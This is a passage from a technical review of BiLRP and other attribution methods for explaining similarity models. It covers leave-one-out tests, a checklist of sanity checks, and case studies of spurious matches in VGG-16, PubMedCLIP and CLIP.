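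None of these works tests both BiLRP and integrated Jacobians on the same model. Opitz and colleagues compare them only conceptually, and Vasileiou and Eberle did not include integrated Jacobians among their baselines. The digit test allows an indirect comparison, because integrated Jacobians with a reference of zeros reduce to Hessian × Product in a ReLU network without biases. If the digit network had no biases, integrated Jacobians would have scored 0.77, the same as Hessian × Product. This equivalence doesn't carry over to Transformers, because their gradients change along the path from the reference to the input.

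Opitz and colleagues think no attribution method is guaranteed to be faithful, and they suggest treating each one as a separate piece of evidence. So a pair of features that both methods rank highly deserves more trust than a pair that only one ranks highly. But if the methods disagree, their results don't show which one is wrong.

### Leave-one-out tests

Leave-one-out deletes one feature, reruns the model and records how much the output changes, so it needs no propagation rules or gradients. You et al. compared LRP with leave-one-out on BERT classifiers for two sets of film reviews, the short sentences of SST and the long reviews of IMDB. They masked one token at a time and correlated the changes in output with each method's relevances.

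They also deleted tokens progressively, once from the least relevant up and once from the most relevant down. The gap between the two curves shows how well a method separates important tokens from unimportant ones:

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
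| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant, as Vasileiou and Eberle do for BiLRP, so the comparison on SST supports their choice. You et al. traced most of the improvement over AttnLRP to the middle and later layers. Even so, a correlation of 0.52 is moderate and one of 0.26 is weak.

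A weak correlation doesn't prove that LRP is wrong. On IMDB, both LRP methods had about twice the deletion gap of leave-one-out. Long reviews repeat themselves, so deleting one word of praise may change little while the others remain. The same thing happens in max-pooling. If the two activations are 5 and 4.9, LRP assigns the full output of 5 to the first, but deleting the first lowers the output by only 0.1. Both numbers are correct, because LRP divides the output among the inputs, while deletion measures how much the output changes. You et al. also caution that masking can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data.

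You et al. cite BiLRP but did not test it, and their models were single-input classifiers. The doubt about LRP still applies to the factors BiLRP uses, and multiplying those factors can make errors worse. With a single embedding entry, the cosine between two outer products is the product of the cosines of their factors. If each factor has a cosine of 0.9 with the correct one, the resulting table has a cosine of 0.81 with the correct table. With many entries, the errors may partly cancel or add up, and no one has measured which happens in a real encoder.

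Leave-one-out does extend to pairs, and similarity models make the extension cheap. Write $x_{\setminus i}$ for the first input without feature i. The joint effect of a pair is the drop in score from deleting both features, minus the drops from deleting each one alone, with the sign reversed. For a dot product this simplifies to

$$\Delta_{ii'} = \langle \phi(x) - \phi(x_{\setminus i}),\; \phi(x') - \phi(x'_{\setminus i'}) \rangle$$

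This is the expression that integrated Jacobians are based on, except that copies of the inputs, each missing one feature, replace the references. The encoder processes each input separately, so the whole table takes one forward pass per feature, one for each intact input, and one matrix product. For two images with 256 patches each, 514 forward passes cover all 65,536 pairs.

In the two-feature ReLU example, deleting feature 1 of x changes its embedding from (1, 3) to (0, 1), and deleting feature 2 changes it to (2, 2). For x', the embedding (2, 4) changes to (0, 1) and (3, 3). The differences give the first row below:

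| Table | Pair 1, 1 | Pair 1, 2 | Pair 2, 1 | Pair 2, 2 | Total | Cosine with the deletion table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| BiLRP, γ = 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 0.982 |
| BiLRP, γ = 0.25 | 10.55 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 14 | 0.993 |
| BiLRP, γ = 1 | 9.20 | 1.47 | 2.20 | 1.13 | 14 | 0.986 |
| BiLRP, γ without limit | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 0.961 |

A small positive γ comes closest here too, although one toy encoder with four pairs isn't enough evidence for a general rule. The deletion table sums to 12 instead of 14, so it doesn't divide up the score. It also misses redundant features, for the reason given above. For short texts, it takes much less compute than BiLRP (two sentences of 20 tokens need only 42 forward passes), so there is little reason not to compute it alongside a BiLRP table.

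### A checklist

The following checks start with the cheapest. The first two look for mistakes in the code, and the others test the explanation itself.

1. Compare the sum of the table with the score, for many pairs of inputs. A gap can come from a bug, from a layer without its proper rule, or from biases. Vasileiou and Eberle did this for 300 samples with SBERT. The sums from Hessian × Product had no visible relation to the model's output, while BiLRP's followed it linearly, and the remaining gap closed when they set the biases to zero. Sums that scatter widely are more worrying than sums that are all off by a similar proportion.

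2. Swap the two inputs. If both branches use the same encoder and rules, the new table must be the transpose of the old one, up to rounding. A difference reveals that the code treats the branches differently, for example by drawing a separate random projection for each or by leaving dropout (random switching-off of neurons) on. A bad propagation rule will pass this test, because it is equally bad in both branches.

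3. Vary γ and, separately, the seed of the random projection. A match that disappears under a new seed was probably projection noise. A match that appears only at one value of γ depends on the rule at least as much as on the model. For a Transformer explained with LRP-0 there is no γ to vary, but the user can compare the two attention rules instead. A match that survives is stable, which isn't the same as correct, since all the settings could share an error.

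4. Randomise the weights of the layers nearest the embedding and compute the table again. The new encoder no longer matches what the old one matched, so the table should change a lot. If it hardly changes, the explanation ignores those layers and mostly reflects the inputs and the lower layers. A large γ makes this failure more likely. The cosine between the two tables is a better measure than a look at the pictures, whose thresholds can hide or exaggerate a change.

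5. Remove the top-ranked pairs from both inputs and compare their joint effects $\Delta_{ii'}$ with BiLRP's scores. As a control, keep the same patches but pair them differently, so that the eye in one image goes with the beak in the other. If the shuffled pairs have equally large joint effects, the explanation has found important patches without finding what matched what. The perturbation test on Transformers could not detect this failure. It is best to repeat the removal with a second kind of filler, such as a blurred patch in place of a grey one, in case the model is reacting to the filler.

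The removal test should include some low-ranked and negative pairs. Möller and colleagues found that the top 5% of token pairs in S-MPNet added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. They had to include at least 78% of all pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 points. They computed their tables with integrated Jacobians, but BiLRP tables also contain large terms that cancel, so a few confirmed matches may leave most of a score unexplained.

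## Using explanations to judge a similarity model

A correct explanation can reveal that a model is bad. The usual worry is the Clever Hans effect, in which a model reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a similarity model might give two X-rays of the same disease a high score because both carry the same kind of printed label. Testing the model on more images from the same source won't reveal this, because those images have the labels too.

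A BiLRP explanation can only raise a suspicion about the similarity model. Confirming it takes evidence that doesn't depend on BiLRP, and the published cases differ a lot in how much of that evidence they provide.

### Choosing a layer

Anyone who reuses VGG-16 for another task has to decide which layer's activations to compare. Eberle and colleagues tried five layers on two collections of faces, Unconstrained Facial Images (UFI) and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). They also tried them on illustrations from the Sphaera corpus, a collection of early modern astronomy textbooks. For each dataset, they explained the similarity between a test image and the training image most similar to it.

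At layer 31, the last before the classifier, the relevance concentrated on the eyes or nose of the faces and on a few lines of the illustrations. At layer 17, it covered much more of each image. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the top layer had become too specialised for its original task. It might capture fine differences around the eyes but keep too little of the rest of the face to identify a person.

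To test this, they trained linear support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on the activations of each layer. The table gives the share of test images that each classifier got right:

| Layer | UFI (605 classes) | LFW (61 classes) | Sphaera (111 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 17 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 24 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
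| 31 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The suspicion was right for faces. Accuracy on UFI falls from 0.62 at layer 17 to 0.19 at layer 31, and on LFW the top layer is the least accurate of the five. For the illustrations, accuracy drops only from 0.98 to 0.96, although the explanation also narrowed. So a narrow explanation is a good reason to test accuracy, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy will fall.

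Part of the loss at layer 31 could come from its coarse grid rather than from specialisation. The faces were 64 pixels wide, which leaves a 2 × 2 grid with 2,048 activations at layer 31, compared with an 8 × 8 grid and 16,384 activations at layer 17. Repeating the experiment with larger images would help to separate the two causes. The number of activations alone can't explain the results, because layer 5 has the most, 65,536, and does worse than layer 17 on every dataset.

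The classifiers also don't use the similarity score. A support vector machine learns how much weight to give each activation, while the dot product weights them all equally. An accuracy of 0.62 therefore doesn't measure how often the most similar training image shows the right person, which is what matters in a face search. Anyone with labelled faces could measure that directly and choose a layer without BiLRP. The explanation is more useful to someone without labels, and it suggests why layer 31 fails.

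### Measuring invariance

A good similarity model should give a high score to two views of the same thing, such as a diver at two points in a somersault. Eberle and colleagues measured this property, called invariance, on sports videos:

$$\text{INV} = \frac{\langle y(x, x') \rangle_{\text{local}}}{\langle y(x, x') \rangle_{\text{global}}}$$

The numerator is the average similarity of frames at most five apart in the same video. The denominator is the average over all pairs of frames, including pairs from different videos. A model that gave every pair the same high score would look perfectly invariant from the numerator alone, but its ratio is only 1. For layers 5, 10, 17, 24 and 31 of VGG-16, the ratios were 2.30, 2.31, 2.43, 2.87 and 4.00, so the top layer appears the most invariant.

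Eberle and colleagues then used BiLRP on some of the nearby frames at layer 31. For a diver turning as she leaves the platform, the relevance was on her body, as it should be. For a footballer taking a corner kick, some of it was on the moving player, but a sizable share was on the corner flag in the background, which is static and can be matched without any invariance. For a golfer, it was on a small, easily overlooked red object in the grass.

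In this case, the Clever Hans effect is in the measurement. The encoder isn't wrong to match the flag, since both frames contain it, but it would be a mistake to read the ratio of 4.00 as evidence that the encoder can follow a moving body. Suppose nearby frames have an average similarity of 8, of which 5 comes from static objects, and the average over all pairs is 2. The ratio is 4, but if static objects add nothing to the average over all pairs, the moving parts alone would give a ratio of only 3 / 2 = 1.5.

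Eberle and colleagues did not calculate this for the real videos, so the size of the overestimate is unknown. They suggest combining explanations with optical flow, which tracks how each part of an image moves between frames, to separate the matches that should count from those that shouldn't. Explaining the pairs in the denominator would also help, because the ratio can rise just because unrelated frames become less similar in the higher layers, and explanations of nearby frames can't reveal that.

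### Repairing the match between rotated illustrations

The Sphaera corpus contains illustrations that differ only by a rotation. Eberle and colleagues explained the high similarity scores of two such pairs and found that the scores came mainly from fixed elements at the centre and the border. The model had largely failed to match the parts that rotated, so it would probably do badly on illustrations without such fixed elements.

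They tried a simple repair, which is to compare the two images in every orientation and keep the highest score:

$$y^{\text{new}}(x, x') = \max_{\tau, \tau'}\, y\big(\tau(x), \tau'(x')\big)$$

Here τ and τ' run over the flips and rotations of the two images. BiLRP still works because these only rearrange an image's pixels. The user finds the pair of orientations with the highest score and explains that score. Elements that look the same at any angle add roughly the same amount in every orientation, so which pair scores highest depends mostly on the elements that look different when rotated.

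The repair only partly worked. In the first pair, the new model matched the letters "tic", which the rotation had moved. In the second, the triangular shadow of a planet still received little relevance, though it is a main part of the drawing. Finding the best angle can't make up for features that the encoder doesn't extract.

Two pictures are also weak evidence that the new score works better across the corpus. With four rotations and their mirror images, each illustration has eight versions, so the new score is the largest of 64 numbers. Unrelated pairs will get higher scores too. If a true match rises from 10 to 14 and an unrelated pair from 6 to 12, the new score makes the two harder to tell apart. Checking this would require a set of known matches and a count of how many are found with the old score and with the new one.

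### Choosing a model for historical tables

About 10,000 of the corpus's 76,000 pages contain numerical tables, and only experts can label their similarity. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* gives the example of two tables of the Sun's declination, its angular distance from the celestial equator. Oronce Finé's table fits on one page and has steps of one degree. Christophorus Clavius's covers nine pages in steps of 5 arc minutes, so only every twelfth value has a counterpart in Finé's table. Even counterparts can differ, as when Finé gives 0°23'22" and Clavius gives 0°24', which isn't Finé's value rounded. Comparing every pair of pages would take about 50 million such judgements.

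Eberle and colleagues therefore designed a "bigram network" to compare pairs of neighbouring digits. Its convolutional layers, trained on a few hundred labelled digits, produce ten maps that show where each digit occurs on the page. For digits j and k, the network then computes at every location

$$a_{jk} = \max_{\tau}\, \min\big(a_j,\, \tau(a_k)\big)$$

where τ shifts the map for the second digit sideways by, for example, 8, 10 or 12 pixels. The minimum is high only if both digits are present side by side, and the maximum allows for different spacing. Adding up each map over the page gives the 100 embedding entries, which roughly count the digit pairs from 00 to 99.

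Eberle and colleagues compared this network with VGG-16 at layer 17 by explaining both models' scores for two tables that they had confirmed by hand were similar. The bigram network matched the same digits in both tables, even when they were in different places on the page. VGG-16 did not distinguish between different pairs of digits, and part of its score came from the table borders. Eberle and colleagues conclude that BiLRP can "clearly establish the superiority" of the bigram network, and stress that one pair of tables was enough.

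One pair of tables is enough to expose a fault in VGG-16, because if borders contribute to its score, it doesn't compare only the numbers. It would take more pairs to show that the bigram network recognizes digits reliably across 359 editions with different typefaces, stains and crooked scans. The network's success here also follows partly from its design, since anything it matches has to pass through the digit detectors. The picture mainly confirms that these detectors ignored the borders on two pages. Both models were also right to give this pair a high score. Two tables with the same layout but different numbers would have been a harder test, because a model that relies on borders would probably still give them a high score.

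Stronger evidence came later. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2024), in *Historical insights at scale*, tested several ways of representing a page on 71 pages of tables that give the Sun's position in the zodiac. They fitted a nearest-neighbour model to half of the pages and measured cluster purity on the other half, meaning how consistently the pages that a model groups together have the same label. The averages over ten random splits were:

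| Representation of a page | Purity |
|---|---|
| Counts of digit pairs | 90% |
| Summed activations for digit pairs | 81% |
| Counts of single digits | 78% |
| VGG-16, last convolutional block | 64% |

This supports the choice made in 2020, although the models aren't quite the same. The original bigram network summed its activations, so the second row is closest to it, and the original comparison used an earlier layer of VGG-16. The table also shows something the BiLRP picture couldn't, which is that counting single digits does almost as well as summing the activations for digit pairs. Most of the original design's advantage over VGG-16 therefore seems to come simply from recognising digits.

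Matching digits is the right reason for a high score only if the question is whether two pages contain the same numbers. Finé's and Clavius's tables express the same relation with different values, so the bigram network could miss the connection, and an explanation showing only matched digits would still look correct. The network also ignores the order of the numbers. In the corpus study, Eberle and colleagues describe two versions of the zodiac table, one for the sixteenth century and one for dates in antiquity. They contain essentially the same numbers, with one set of columns shifted by a few days, and the model treats them as the same table. Drawing only the matches for the digit pair 30 showed historians the shift, which can't be seen from the score.

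### Text in X-rays and photographs

Kauffmann and colleagues examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. When they compared chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, BiLRP traced the similarity to text-like annotations on the images, not to signs of disease. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's embeddings had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative images) of 88.6%, but its errors depended heavily on where the images came from. It made no false diagnoses on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, but had a 40% false positive rate on images from a more varied GitHub collection.

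That 40% is 10 out of 25 images, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59%. These figures come from the 2024 preprint. The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of its authors work.

The error rate is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two collections differ in more than their annotations. A direct test would erase the annotations and run the classifier again. Kauffmann and colleagues did an experiment of this type with photographs of trucks. BiLRP had shown that CLIP relied on a logo in the corner to match two garbage trucks, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders trained on images alone, matched the trucks themselves. Adding a logo to every photograph made it useless for telling the eight types of truck apart. For a second task, with 16 types of fish,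 BiLRP had shown all three encoders matching the people in the photographs, so Kauffmann and colleagues kept only photographs with people and rebalanced the classes. The accuracies in percent were:

| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
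| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck experiment is the most convincing of these cases. The encoder that relied on the logo lost 4.5 points, and the two that did not use it lost almost nothing. Kauffmann and colleagues then removed the most text-responsive feature maps from an early layer of CLIP, and its accuracy on images with logos rose back to 85.0%.

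The fish results are less clear. The supervised network, which learned from class labels, also lost 2 points, so photographs with people may be harder. CLIP lost only 2.7 points, although BiLRP had shown that it focused on faces. An explanation can therefore reveal a wrong reason without showing how much it lowers accuracy.

### From a few pairs to many

Most of these explanations cover one or two pairs that the researchers picked by hand, so they can show that a fault exists but not how common it is. For the faces, Eberle and colleagues chose the training image by a rule, but they describe the video clips only as a selection, and Kauffmann and colleagues call their two X-ray pairs exemplary.

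Explaining randomly chosen pairs can reveal a model's faults if the sample is large enough. A fault that affects 5% of pairs has a 40% chance of appearing in a random sample of ten, and a 95% chance in a sample of 59. Ten explanations without a visible fault are therefore weak evidence that a model is sound. The sample should also include pairs with low scores, because a model can miss true matches as well as find false ones.

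Looking through hundreds of pictures is slow. Eberle and colleagues mention SpRAy, which sorts large numbers of explanations into recurring patterns, as one way to screen many pairs. If a user already suspects a particular pattern, measuring it directly is simpler. For the table borders, a user could mark the borders on a few hundred random pages and compute the share of absolute relevance that involves the borders. This sample should exclude the pairs that first raised the suspicion. If the share is high, the next step is to change the borders and see whether the scores change, as in the truck experiment.

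An explanation helps only if the user can recognise a wrong reason for a match. In one of Eberle and colleagues' examples, VGG-16 matched a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. That is a mistake in a search for horses but sensible in a search for farm animals. Even a layperson would see a match based on printed text in X-rays as a warning sign, but it might take a radiologist to judge a match between two areas of lung.

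Some wrong reasons are also hard to see in an explanation based on pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a detector that finds manufacturing defects by comparing product photographs with images of intact products. An LRP heatmap put most of the relevance on the real defects and some on the background, for no obvious reason. They had to split the relevance by spatial frequency to find that the background part came mostly from very fine detail. When a smoother resizing method removed this detail from the photographs, the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. BiLRP's lines have the same limitation, because they show which patches matched but not whether the match was in shape, colour or fine texture.
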